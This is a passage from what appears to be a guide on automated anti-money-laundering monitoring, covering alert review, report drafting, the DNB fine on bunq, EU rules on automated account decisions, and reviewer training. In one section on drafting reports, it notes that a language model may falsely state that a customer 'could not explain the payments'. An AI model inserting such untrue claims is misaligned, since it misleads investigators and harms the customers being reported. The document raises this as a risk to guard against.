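*Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), a ruling by the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), requires an investigation to go deep enough to establish from concrete, objective information whether there is a plausible explanation or whether the answers raise new questions. Under that test, the analyst can close the alert if Marek's invoices match and all six people own phone shops, but she should escalate it if she finds no business for four of them and every invoice has the same number.

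Software can recommend closing or escalating an alert, but this encourages automation bias. The bank could hide the recommendation until the analyst has entered her own view. This takes little extra time and shows the bank how often her view differs from the recommendation.

If she escalates the alert, a senior investigator checks the case and the responsible officer decides whether to file a report. Software can help keep these decisions consistent by finding earlier cases with similar payments and showing what the bank did, so that the officer does not report Marek after clearing another shop on the same facts. The officer should still decide for herself, because the earlier cases may contain the same mistake.

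### Drafting the report

The report needs a narrative that explains what happened and why the bank finds it suspicious. In the less innocent version of Marek's case, it might read:

> Between 2 and 29 March, six individuals paid €38,000 in large transfers and €14,000 in smaller ones to a phone-repair shop that normally receives about €6,000 a month. The owner sent €36,500 to a company abroad in separate payments, each within two days of a large transfer. He said he was buying phones for other shops. We found no business for four of the six individuals, and all his invoices have the same number.

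A language model can turn the case file into such a text in seconds. It may also write that the owner "could not explain the payments" even though he gave an explanation. This false statement would make the report more convincing, and an investigator at the financial intelligence unit would have no easy way to check it.

Small error rates add up in a long narrative, as they do along a chain of AI steps. If a draft makes 20 factual statements, each with a hypothetical, independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of such drafts would contain at least one error.

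The bank can reduce the risk by taking dates and amounts directly from its database and linking every other statement to a document in the file. The analyst should also write the reason for suspicion herself, in a sentence or two, before the model drafts the rest. Otherwise she may adopt a plausible reason from the model's draft, and the officer will be reviewing that instead of her own judgement.

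A bank that uses another company's model must also keep the case secret. The ban on tipping off in Article 73 covers disclosure to third persons, so the bank should check in advance whether the provider, or anyone working for it, can see the case file.

Automated drafting may become easier in the EU because reports will have a common format. AMLA began consulting on a draft format on 2 July 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA consults on draft ITS on the format for reporting suspicions* (2026). A form with fixed fields for parties, accounts and amounts would leave less for a language model to write, which is probably an advantage.

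### Recording why the bank did not report

Under Article 77 of the European Union's regulation, a bank must keep a record of each assessment, including the information it considered and the result, even when it makes no report. It must generally keep this record for five years after the customer relationship ends.

FinCEN had previously encouraged US banks to document decisions not to file a suspicious activity report, but its 2025 FAQs confirm that this is voluntary and that a short statement is usually enough. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* reports that Under Secretary Hurley of the US Treasury had acknowledged banks' complaints about an "increasingly onerous level of documentation".

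Without a record of the reasons, nobody can later tell a careful decision from a careless one. The complaint is understandable, because a bank that closes thousands of false alerts could spend more time explaining than investigating, but a useful reason can be short. In Marek's file, "Not unusual" would be useless, while "Invoices match all payments; all six payers own phone shops" takes a few seconds to write and a colleague can check it. US banks would do well to keep such one-line reasons even though they don't have to.

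Software can fill in most of the record, such as which documents the analyst opened and when. A drop-down list of reasons makes records uniform, but "explained by customer" does not show what the explanation was, so the analyst should add at least one fact from the case.

### Closing alerts automatically

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 alerts a month. A model scores each one, and software closes the 4,000 with the lowest scores. Analysts then review a random sample of 400 closed alerts and find 2 that they would have escalated. That is 0.5% of the sample, which suggests that the software wrongly closed about 20 of the 4,000.

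This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two cases. The upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 72 a month. The method used to calculate this interval gives a range that includes the true figure at least 95% of the time. The table shows how the range changes with the result and the sample size.

| Closed alerts sampled | Wrongly closed alerts found | Estimated total per month | 95% range per month |
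|---|---|---|---|
| 400 in one month | 0 | 0 | 0 to 37 |
| 400 in one month | 2 | 20 | 2 to 72 |
| 4,800 over a year | 24 | 20 | 13 to 30 |

Finding no missed cases in one month's sample is therefore weak evidence that the software catches everything. A year of samples gives a much better estimate, provided the model and the customers' behaviour stay the same. However, launderers will change their behaviour if they learn which payments attract no attention.

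Whether 20 wrongly closed alerts are acceptable depends on how much analyst time the bank saves. If each alert takes an analyst 15 minutes, reading all 4,000 takes 1,000 hours a month and reading only the sample takes 100, saving 900. After the bank corrects the 2 wrongly closed alerts in the sample, about 18 remain, or one for every 50 hours saved. At the upper limit, 70 remain, or one for every 13 hours saved.

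The sample measures only what analysts would have noticed. If they overlook half of the real cases, the 4,000 closed alerts contain about 40 real cases, but analysts who read every alert would have found only 20. The estimate is therefore fairly good for comparing automatic closing with human review, but it understates how much crime both miss.

The strongest argument for automatic closing is that the bank can use the saved time elsewhere. The 900 hours saved would give analysts nine more minutes for each of the other 6,000 alerts. If they found more than 18 additional cases in that time, the bank would detect more suspicious activity than before. If the bank cuts the analysts' jobs instead, it accepts more missed cases in exchange for lower costs.

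Some alerts should go to a person regardless of their score, such as those about high-risk customers or people the bank has reported before. The bank should also limit how many alerts about one customer the software can close. Five small alerts in five months may each look harmless but together form a pattern that an analyst would recognise.

The model also learns from the analysts' past decisions, including their mistakes. If analysts always closed alerts about a certain kind of shop without investigating them, the model will give such alerts low scores, and nobody will look at them. The random sample helps here too, because it gives the model newly checked cases to learn from.

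US bank supervisors now give less guidance on the models banks use against money laundering. In April 2026, they withdrew a 2021 statement on managing the risks of these models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They replaced it and other documents with general guidance on models. This guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

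The new guidance also excludes simple fixed rules, such as a cash threshold, and generative and agentic AI. It can cover a statistical model that scores alerts, but not a language model that reads and closes them. The supervisors planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, and the OCC's later framework for examiners covers such decisions without creating new requirements. In the meantime, a bank that lets an AI agent close alerts has to design most of its own safeguards.

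### The fine on bunq

On 6 May 2025, DNB fined the online bank bunq €2.6 million for poor monitoring of four high-risk customers between January 2021 and May 2022. Dutch banks must report "unusual" transactions, and the authorities then examine which are suspicious. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), bunq investigated some alerts too superficially or not at all. It also could not show why it had reported some transactions and not others with similar characteristics.

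Techzine's *Bunq bank hit with €2.6M fine for insufficient money laundering monitoring* reports that bunq did report the four customers, but not all of their suspicious transactions. The fine shows that a bank can report a customer and still fail in its duty to monitor.

bunq objected to the fine at length, in a document of about 130 pages. It argued that no monitoring system is watertight and that it could miss fewer cases only by accepting more false alerts. This is true, as the example with 100,000 customers showed. DNB accepted that a system cannot catch everything but answered that the bank's monitoring as a whole must still be thorough, especially for high-risk customers.

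One customer's payments had produced no alert, although DNB found the pattern striking, particularly given her young age. Two other customers had made payments that triggered no alert, although their much smaller payments sometimes did. DNB reasoned that an analyst who looks at a customer's whole history when reviewing an alert can notice similar payments that the system missed. The bank can then examine those payments and improve its rules. This is a good reason for analysts, and for software that closes alerts, not to judge each alert in isolation.

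bunq also said that its analysts had assessed every alert, sometimes in batches, without recording each assessment separately. It argued that a missing record does not prove a missing review. DNB held that the bank bears the risk of poor records. bunq had supplied the lists of batches only with its objection. They had no dates, and DNB could not match the entries for one customer to the alerts it already knew about. Many alerts, some from early 2021, still had a status in mid-2022 that bunq explained as allowing the analyst to wait for the customer's answer.

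DNB's reply is convincing on this point. Reviewing related alerts together can be better than separately, because the analyst sees the pattern. But the bank must be able to say which alerts were in the batch, what the analyst examined and what she concluded.

bunq further complained that the four customers were not representative. DNB had requested the files of 26 customers and later added ten, four of which bunq chose itself. It deliberately focused on high-risk customers, so the fine is good evidence that bunq handled four of them poorly but weak evidence about how it treated most of its customers.

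DNB rejected the objection on 14 October 2025, and bunq appealed on 24 November, so the fine was not final when DNB last updated its notice, in December 2025. Payment Expert's *DNB fines bunq $3 million for AML monitoring failures* (2025) reports that bunq defended its technology as advanced and said it had since strengthened its systems.

Mason Hayes & Curran report that bunq won a court case in 2022 against DNB's ban on the bank's use of AI for monitoring. According to DNB, the victory was partial because the court upheld its instructions on checking the source of customers' money and on politically exposed persons, such as ministers. DNB fined bunq in 2025 for what it failed to notice and follow up. A bank that used only simple rules could have made the same mistakes, so the fine does not reverse the 2022 ruling on AI.

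### Other failures to follow up alerts

In July 2026, DNB (2026) announced a €2.65 million fine on CCV, a payment company. CCV had closed transactions "in bulk" without justification and forwarded alerts to a department that did not review them. Its records might have shown that each of these alerts had gone to a person, even though nobody had made a decision about them.

CCV also failed to feed all transactions into its monitoring system fully and on time for more than two years. For 23 months, the system lacked proper profiles of 4,200 merchants, about 8% of the total. Metro Bank in Britain had a larger gap. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the Financial Conduct Authority fined it £16.7 million in 2024 because its system had not monitored over 60 million transactions, worth more than £51 billion. Better analysts would have made little difference, since the system produced no alerts on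 those payments for them to review.

The same firm reports a July 2025 finding by the European Banking Authority that more than half of the serious compliance failures in the authority's database involved improper use of compliance technology, often because the institutions lacked expertise and oversight. Supervisors report only failures to this database, so the figure does not measure how often the technology works well.

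### What bank managers said

Turksen, Benson and Adamyk interviewed twelve people in September and October 2022 for *Legal implications of automated suspicious transaction monitoring* (2024): seven managers at Ukrainian commercial banks, two at the central bank and three at technology firms in Estonia, Poland and Ukraine. The commercial banks were among Ukraine's 20 largest.

The managers were enthusiastic about AI in general but cautious about using complicated models to monitor transactions. Their banks mostly used fixed rules, simple statistical models and diagrams of the links between customers, mainly because laws and sanctions lists kept changing during the war. One bank revised its monitoring rules at least every two weeks, and its own staff could do this quickly when the rules were simple.

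They also wanted the software to show why it had flagged a payment, because an employee had to make the final decision. One developer preferred the term "augmented intelligence" for programs that support this employee. All the banks said they had enough staff to handle risky transactions, which may explain why they felt little pressure to close alerts automatically.

The study is based on twelve interviews with senior managers and developers, which cannot show what analysts did with the alerts. The managers also had a reason to describe their procedures as careful. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, so they provide little evidence about narratives drafted by language models. The finding about rules that staff can change themselves is still useful, because a bank that buys a model it cannot adjust may have to wait for the vendor to update it while analysts work through alerts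 that a new law has made irrelevant.

### Too many reports or too few

The managers whom Turksen and colleagues interviewed expected a fine if the system missed a risky payment, but they did not have the same fear of reporting too much. In the EU, Article 72 strengthens the incentive to report by protecting banks and their staff from liability for reports made in good faith, even if no crime took place. The protection is necessary because few people would otherwise report a suspicion they could not prove. But it means an officer who is unsure will usually find it safer to report.

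Filing more suspicious activity reports can lead to less crime being detected. Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer considers 200 escalated cases a month, 58 of which involve crime, and that the financial intelligence unit has time to examine 100 reports from her bank. If she reports only the 60 strongest cases, 50 of which involve crime, the unit examines them all and finds 50 crimes. If she reports all 200, the unit has to choose 100 to examine, and if it chooses at random, it finds about 29.

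The result changes if the unit can rank the reports well or search them years later. A weak report about a payment from 2026 may become valuable in 2029 if the police investigate the recipient. This is the best argument for reporting doubtful cases. However, the bank's own records often contain the same information, and the police can obtain them once they know whom to investigate.

US policy has moved towards fewer low-value reports. In a press release on its answers, FinCEN (2025) quotes Hurley's aim to "de-prioritize low-value activity". After each report, banks do not need a separate review to check whether the activity has continued, as long as their normal monitoring would detect it. They may still report continuing activity in 90-day periods, with the first follow-up due on day 150.

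This is compatible with the Dutch fines, because FinCEN wants banks to spend less time on routine cases, while DNB fined bunq for neglecting high-risk ones. A bank that closed obvious false alerts quickly and investigated customers like Marek properly could satisfy both. If his invoices matched and all six payers owned phone shops, a report filed just to be safe would add an innocent man to a police database and take an investigator's time away from another case.

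## Refusing, restricting or closing an account after an automated flag

Customers never learn about a suspicious activity report, but they notice when a bank refuses them an account, holds a payment, asks for more documents or closes their account. Software can trigger any of these actions. Because most alerts are false, a bank that restricted every flagged customer would mostly restrict people who had done nothing wrong. People can often manage without a loan, but without an account they will struggle to receive wages or pay rent.

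In the EU, Article 76(5) of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will govern automated decisions of this kind from 10 July 2027. Until then, banks must follow Article 22 of the GDPR and national law.

### What wrongful refusals look like

In 2022 a Slovenian bank refused a man a basic payment account because he was on a US sanctions list. No court had convicted him of the offence behind the listing, and neither the United Nations, the EU nor Slovenia had sanctioned him. On 11 June 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that the listing alone did not justify refusing him, according to its press release *Banking services* (2026). Consumers who live legally in the EU have a right to a basic account. A bank may consider a foreign listing, but it may refuse an account only if an individual assessment shows that it cannot manage the risk with proportionate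 measures.

A commentary on Mondaq concludes that banks need "case-specific decision-making, not algorithmic screening outcomes". The Court's press release does not mention algorithms, and an employee who refused everyone on the list would make the same mistake as software that did. The EBA's *Guidelines on MLTF risk management and access to financial services* (2023) already asked banks to document refusals and keep them proportionate and non-discriminatory.

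There is less evidence on how common wrongful decisions are. In August 2026 the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on bills, wrote that research had shown that people sometimes face discrimination from financial institutions. It also doubted that the new EU rules would automatically improve matters. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch foundation that campaigns for privacy, quotes this advice and wants a ban on automated risk profiling to combat money laundering. Wrongful closures are hard to count because a bank that closes an account rarely finds out whether the customer was a criminal.

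### Which data the software may use

Article 76(5) of the European Union's regulation allows decisions that result from automated processes, including AI, under three conditions. Condition (a) limits the data to what the bank obtained under Chapter III, which governs customer due diligence (checks on who customers are and how they use their accounts). This data includes identity documents, occupation and source of funds. It also includes transactions, because Chapter III requires banks to monitor them. It does not obviously include browsing data collected for marketing.

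Past suspicious activity reports are harder to classify, because the duty to report is in Chapter V. On a strict reading, software that decides about accounts may not use an earlier report as an input, although it is an obvious warning sign. The same reading could prevent a bank from training a model on which alerts led to reports. A bank could argue that the condition covers the data used for a particular decision, not the data used to train the model. This interpretation is more practical, but it is risky to rely on because "processing" has a broad meaning in data protection law. A bank that buys a model now should find out how well it would work without past reports.

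AMLA (2026) consulted until 3 September on draft guidelines for ongoing monitoring, a Chapter III duty. According to Privacy First, the draft includes IP addresses and device location among the events that should prompt a review of a customer. If AMLA keeps these items, banks can argue that condition (a) permits such data. Privacy First objects that people connect from workplaces and cafés and often have good reasons to hide their location.

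Banks may also receive warnings about a customer from other banks in an information-sharing partnership. Article 75 requires them to assess such a warning themselves before they act on it. Recital 147 adds that they should not deny anyone basic financial services on the basis of shared information.

Article 76(4) prohibits the commercial use of personal data processed under the regulation, so a bank that fed money-laundering alerts into its credit model would probably break the law.

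### Which decisions need a person

Condition (b) requires a person to intervene meaningfully in any decision to open or refuse an account, to keep or end a customer relationship, or to raise or lower the level of checks on a customer. It also covers decisions to carry out or refuse an "occasional transaction", meaning one outside a lasting relationship, such as a cash transfer for someone without an account.

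This list is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it includes decisions that favour the customer and decisions with minor effects. Suppose software handles 10,000 account applications a month and would refuse 500. At six minutes each, human review would take 50 hours for the refusals alone and 1,000 hours for all 10,000 applications. Banks that open accounts within minutes on a phone will therefore want to know exactly what "subject to meaningful human intervention" means.

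The requirement for human intervention could mean that a person must act before each decision takes effect. The intervention has to "ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of the decision and, unlike in the GDPR, does not depend on a request from the customer. But under recital 150, banks should be able to use automated decision-making as set out in Article 22. If a person always had to intervene first, the listed decisions would not be solely automated, and the recital would matter only for decisions outside the list.

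The first reading is safer for refusals and closures, because a later correction may not undo the harm. For approvals, a bank could let software open the account but block payments until an employee has looked at the file. Checking only a sample of approvals is hard to reconcile with the words "any decision".

"Accuracy" and "appropriateness" are different tests. The Slovenian bank's match was accurate, since the man was on the list, but the list alone did not make refusal appropriate. A reviewer needs to confirm that the name and date of birth match, and also consider whether a milder measure, such as a limit on foreign transfers, would be enough.

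The regulation already requires human intervention in the listed decisions to be meaningful. The foundation Privacy First complains that AMLA's draft guidelines never say this, but guidelines cannot lower the regulation's standard. An account reviewer has to judge whether the bank understands the customer's business and can manage the risk. The reviewer does not have to judge whether a flagged person is a criminal, which Privacy First doubts anyone can do.

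Article 18 forbids a bank from outsourcing the decision on a customer's risk profile or the decision to accept a customer. A vendor can supply the score, but the bank must decide how to act on it.

### Explanation and challenge

Under condition (c), the customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, "except in relation to a report". The exception covers the suspicious activity report but does not expressly cover an account closure based on the same facts, so the customer can still challenge the closure.

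However, Article 73 forbids the bank from disclosing that it has assessed the customer's transactions for suspicion, that it has made or will make a report, or that it may carry out an analysis. It contains no exception for explanations under Article 76. Where the two articles conflict, the bank should probably withhold the forbidden information and explain the rest.

| Decision by software | Must a person intervene under Article 76(5)? | Can the customer get an explanation and challenge it? |
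|---|---|---|
| Open or refuse an account | Yes | Yes, without tipping off |
| Close an account | Yes | Yes, without tipping off |
| Raise or lower the level of checks | Yes | Yes, without tipping off |
| Refuse an occasional transaction | Yes | Yes, without tipping off |
| Hold one payment for an existing customer | Probably not | Yes, without tipping off |
| Stop all of a customer's payments indefinitely | Arguably yes | Yes, without tipping off |
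| File a suspicious activity report | Not on the list | No |
| Close an alert | Not on the list | In practice no, because the bank may not disclose the assessment |

### Holding a payment

The entry on holding one payment is uncertain because condition (b) mentions only occasional transactions. Read literally, it protects a stranger who wants to send €1,500 in cash more than a customer of 20 years whose rent payment the software has stopped. A hold is arguably a decision not to "maintain" the relationship. That argument works for an account frozen for weeks, but it seems weak for a single payment. The data limit and the right to an explanation would still apply, as would Article 22 of the GDPR if the hold seriously affected the customer.

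An instant payment in euros has to arrive within ten seconds, so software must either let it through or stop it, and a person can only review the result afterwards. As in the Uber case, a block counts as automated until someone has reviewed it, so the bank should aim to review blocks quickly.

Suppose software stops 600 instant payments a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and 540 of them are legitimate. If reviewers work only from nine to five on weekdays, a payment stopped just after five on Friday waits 64 hours. By Monday morning 1,600 payments are waiting, 1,440 of them legitimate, and reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 133 hours. Reviewing 600 payments a day takes 50 hours, so the bank could avoid the backlog with an average of about two reviewers on duty around the clock, and a few more at busy times.

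The bank can also ask the customer to confirm the payment in its app. This clears many legitimate payments within seconds, but it fails when a fraudster has persuaded the customer to send the money, because the customer will confirm it. So a reviewer should still phone the customer if the amount is large and the recipient is new.

When a bank suspects that someone is stealing from a customer, the customer is its best source of information, and the bank can explain exactly why it stopped the payment. It has to be more careful about what it says if the customer may be laundering money, for instance by passing on stolen funds that arrived an hour earlier. Reviewers therefore need to check where the money came from before they call the customer.

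If the software lets an instant payment through and an analyst later finds it suspicious, the bank can use the exception for payments it could not hold, but it must report the payment immediately. According to recital 144, banks may not use this exception for assets they must freeze under UN terrorism sanctions.

### One alert and two reviewers

The case of Marek, the phone-repair shop owner, shows why a bank needs to decide separately whether to report a customer and what to do with the account. Suppose the officer has reported him because four of his payers have no known business and the invoice numbers are identical. The software also raises his risk rating to high and recommends closing the account. The rating and the closure are listed decisions, so the bank gives them to an account reviewer who does not know whether the officer has made a report.

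The reviewer writes to Marek on 10 April and asks for delivery notes and contracts, as part of the normal duty to keep customer information up to date. He sends delivery notes for 260 phones at €200 each, which match the €52,000 he received. He explains that he copied the same invoice template every time, and that four of his buyers resell phones online without a registered business. The reviewer finds their sales pages, keeps the account open and confirms the high rating, so the bank must update his information at least once a year.

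Marek now has both a report against him and an open account because the officer and the account reviewer had different questions to decide. The officer had to decide whether there were reasonable grounds for suspicion, and the reviewer had to decide whether the bank could understand and manage the risk. The officer can send the delivery notes to the financial intelligence unit, which may conclude that Marek is innocent.

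Under Article 21, a bank that cannot complete its checks must end the relationship and consider making a report. If Marek had never answered, the bank would have had to close his account because of the missing documents, whether or not the original alert was justified.

Using two reviewers costs more, and their work can conflict. For example, the account reviewer might close the account while the police are tracing the money. The officer should therefore be able to delay a closure without giving a reason.

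### Explaining the decision without tipping off

The account reviewer should draft the reply, because someone who does not know about a report cannot hint at it. The reporting officer should clear every letter that follows a monitoring alert before it goes out, even if the bank has made no report. If she cleared only letters to customers she had reported, her colleagues could work out which customers had been reported. Letters that do not follow an alert, such as a request to replace an expired passport, can go out without her clearance. For instant payments, she can approve standard texts in advance.

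Had Marek ignored the request and a reminder, the letter might read:

> On 10 April and 4 May we asked you for delivery notes and contracts for the phones you sell, and we have not received them. We have to understand our customers' business to keep their accounts open. We will therefore close your account on 31 July. If you disagree, you can send us the documents and ask an employee who was not involved to review the decision.

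This explanation is true, and Marek can act on it. The officer can check such a letter by asking whether the bank would send the same text to a customer who is missing the same documents but has not been reported. If so, the customer cannot tell from the letter whether the bank has filed a report.

| Situation | What the reply may say | What it must leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Missing documents | Which documents, when the bank asked and how to send them | Any alert that prompted the request |
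| Suspected theft from the customer | Which payment the bank stopped and why it looked like fraud | Any suspicion about the customer |
| Payment on hold while the authorities consider a report | That the bank cannot complete the payment yet, and whom to contact | The report, the assessment and the authorities |
| Closure based only on suspicion | That the agreement is ending, when, how to withdraw any available money and how to complain | The suspicion, and any invented reason |

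Closures based only on suspicion are the hardest to explain because the bank has no reason it may disclose, and a false one would send the customer looking for a problem that does not exist. It is better to ask the customer about the payments first, in a letter the officer has cleared. The customer's answer may resolve the doubt, as Marek's did, or give the bank a reason it can state openly.

Customers may also phone to ask whether the bank has reported them. Staff should tell everyone that the bank never answers this question. If they said "no" to customers who had not been reported and refused to answer the others, the refusal would reveal the report. The simplest protection is to keep reports off the screens of staff who talk to customers.

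When a customer challenges a closure, a reviewer who did not make the decision should look at the evidence again and be able to restore the account. Privacy First's proposals for AMLA's guidelines would help, including enough time to reply, a phone call if an answer is unsatisfactory and a reviewer who knows the customer's line of business.

### Notice before an account closes

The United Kingdom has made its rules on account closures stricter. *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (HM Treasury, 2025) apply to open-ended contracts that customers sign on or after 28 April 2026. The bank must give 90 days' notice, up from two months, and enough detail for the customer to understand why it is closing the account. It must also explain how to complain to the bank and any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes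 between customers and financial firms.

Before this, these payment rules did not require banks to explain a closure. According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025), customers were unlikely to understand the reasons, and some received less than two months' notice. The Treasury expects the changes to cost payment firms £76.1 million over ten years.

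The exceptions to the notice requirement matter most after an automated flag. A bank need not give notice if it cannot complete the required customer checks, or if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use the account in connection with a serious crime. An earlier draft required a reasonable belief, but HM Treasury accepted that this would be too difficult to meet. An unreviewed alert should still not be enough, because a bank that immediately closed every flagged account would deny notice to many innocent customers.

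Under the exceptions, a bank that normally explains closures may close an account overnight without explanation, and the customer can then guess that the bank suspects a crime. The regulations permit this silence but do not require it, so the bank can still send a short notice that gives the closing date and says how to complain, provided that this does not tip off the customer or break another law.

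The new rights will take years to reach most people, because customers who opened their accounts before 28 April 2026 remain under the old two-month rule. These payment regulations still give those customers no general right to an explanation.

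## Choosing, training and staffing reviewers

The reviewer who kept Marek's account open needed to know what paperwork a phone trader produces and have time to read it. A bank has to find people with suitable knowledge, teach them how its software goes wrong, and employ enough of them. EU law requires all of this in general terms and leaves most of the detail to the bank.

### What the law asks of reviewers

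Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires a bank that uses a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The July 2026 amendments did not change this wording, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the current text. The duty applies to credit systems from December 2027.

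A reviewer can have some of these qualities and lack others. An experienced underwriter may judge loans well without any training on the scoring model, and a well-trained one may have nobody to ask when the model does something odd. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. Training records, test results and figures on the time reviewers spend on each file would be much better evidence.

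Article 4 of the AI Act concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge that people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. It covers every kind of AI, so it also applies to staff who use a model that ranks money-laundering alerts. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new text. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level" of literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) calls the change pragmatic and stresses that the duty remains.

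The change makes little difference for credit reviewers. A bank that runs a good course does not breach Article 4 just because one underwriter learned nothing from it. But if the bank lets that underwriter oversee the credit model, it will have trouble showing that the underwriter has the "necessary competence" required by Article 26(2).

From July 2027, the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will set stricter rules for individual employees. Under Article 13, a bank must assess the skills, knowledge and integrity of employees who take part directly in its compliance work, both before they start and regularly afterwards. The compliance officer approves the content of the assessment. Article 12 requires continuing training suited to each person's job, and the bank must keep records that prove it took place. Employees must also disclose close ties to customers and may not work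 on those customers' cases, so an employee who was Marek's business partner could not review Marek's alert.

The regulation also requires sufficient staff but doesn't specify a number. It gave AMLA until 10 July 2026 to issue guidelines on internal controls, including how many people banks allocate to compliance. AMLA has asked to deliver some of its mandates in phases, according to EIMF's *From Rulemaking to Supervision*.

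Article 33 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders' staff to keep up appropriate knowledge of granting credit and of consumer rights. Governments set the minimum level of knowledge, and supervisors can ask lenders for evidence of it. The article does not mention algorithms, but data protection law partly makes up for this. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) cites an Austrian court ruling that an organisation must train and instruct reviewers not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

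### What a training course should contain

A course should begin with what the model was built to predict, because the name of a score can mislead. A credit score mostly leaves out affordability, as Ana's budget showed. A model trained on analysts' past decisions predicts which alerts an analyst would have escalated, not who was laundering money.

Reviewers also need a list of relevant information the model does not receive, so they know where their own work can add something. For Ana's loan application, that would include a signed job contract and the creditor's letter confirming that she had repaid her debt. An alert model usually receives the size and timing of a payment but not the reason for it.

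The bank should teach reviewers how the model fails, using examples from its own files, such as an entry that a creditor never updated or two customers with the same name. ADGM's *Data subject rights* (2025), guidance from Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, recommends that reviewers learn how often a system might be wrong. But an overall error rate can be misleading. If 5% of all refusals are wrong, the error rate might still be 50% among applicants who dispute an entry in their credit file, who are the most likely to ask for a review.

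A score is easier to interpret as a frequency. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 borrowers with Ana's 612 points default, compared with 74 of every 1,000 with the required 620. The two groups are almost equally risky, so modest new evidence could justify approving her. An underwriter who sees only the word "refuse" in red may think she is far riskier than someone just above the cut-off.

An explanation describes the model's calculation, which may rest on false data. The screen may correctly show that the model deducted 29 points from Ana's score for an unpaid debt, even though she had paid it. Some explanations are also approximations. ADGM suggests a technique called LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simpler one for cases similar to the one being explained, and the approximation may be poor.

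ADGM also suggests showing reviewers the model's confidence, so that they do more when it is low. This is useful as long as reviewers understand that the model can be highly confident even when its input data is wrong. They should distrust both the score and the explanation when the customer disputes the data or is unlike those the model was trained on, or when the stated reason does not fit the documents.

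Reviewers should practise writing reasons for agreeing with the software as well as for rejecting its output. As with closed alerts, one line is enough if it contains a fact a colleague can check.

Discrimination is hard to recognise in a single file. A model that never uses ethnic origin may still disadvantage an ethnic group through postcodes, but a reviewer sees only one applicant at a time. The bank should therefore also show reviewers figures for groups of applicants. If one district produces 10% of applications but 30% of refusals, reviewers should ask the model's developers why. Lower incomes may explain the difference, but reviewers do not have to determine that alone.

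Reviewers can discriminate too. In a simple exercise, the trainer gives half the class a file with one name and the other half the same file with a different name, then compares their decisions. With 20 trainees, any difference could easily be due to chance, but the discussion afterwards is still worthwhile.

### Training for each job

Underwriters, alert analysts and reporting officers use different software and make different mistakes, so a single training course for all of them would waste much of their time.

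| | Credit underwriter | Alert analyst | Reporting officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | Is this applicant likely to repay? | Is there a plausible explanation for these payments? | Are there reasonable grounds for suspicion? |
| Subject knowledge | Payslips, credit files, affordability, consumer rights | Laundering patterns, customers' trades, company records | Reporting law, secrecy, what the authorities can use |
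| Software | How each input changes the score | What the ranking and the case summary leave out | How drafts and searches for earlier cases go wrong |
| Possible discrimination | Postcodes or job types that stand in for origin or sex | Treating foreign names or transfers to family abroad as suspicious in themselves | Reports that concentrate on one community without good grounds |
| Useful exercise | Explaining a refusal to a colleague who plays the applicant | Finding the small payments that a summary omitted | Checking each statement in a drafted report against the file |

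The account reviewer in Marek's case would need the analyst's knowledge of trades and the underwriter's experience in talking to customers. The reviewer's training should not use live cases that would reveal whether the officer has filed a report.

### Whether training and explanations change behaviour

Experiments give only mixed support for the idea that a course like this makes reviewers better at catching errors. In three experiments in a medical context, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that warning people about AI's biases and errors reduced how far they adopted those biases. This is encouraging, because giving a warning takes little effort.

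By contrast, a preprint by Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance, according to the reading list in *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a lesson on checking AI's judgements. Warnings about one system's errors may work better than general education about AI, but the studies used different tasks, so the comparison is weak. AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, also argues that training is not enough, because trained doctors still show substantial automation bias.

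It may also matter whether the software is too harsh or too lenient. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly varied whether the score was too high or too low and whether it was attributed to a person or to AI, then measured how far the experts corrected it. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* takes its title and its lesson from this experiment. If underwriters behave the same way, they may accept wrongful refusals too readily, and a course should use more examples of refusals than of approvals. A bank would have to check this with its own staff, because marking schoolwork is quite different from lending. One of the researchers told Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

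Simply telling reviewers to be more sceptical could make their decisions worse. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated their own accuracy. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. Warning reviewers about the dangers of AI would probably not increase their effort and might lead them to reject correct predictions more often. Training should therefore concentrate on recognising when the software is likely to be wrong.

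Explanations can also do harm. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes research by Pesapane and colleagues in which wrong AI output misled radiologists, and explanations could make the error more persuasive. The researchers suggest writing down a first impression before looking at the AI's result. A bank analyst could do the same before seeing the software's recommendation on an alert. The researchers also suggest teaching from cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. A bank could do this cheaply, since it already has files in which a customer later proved the software wrong.

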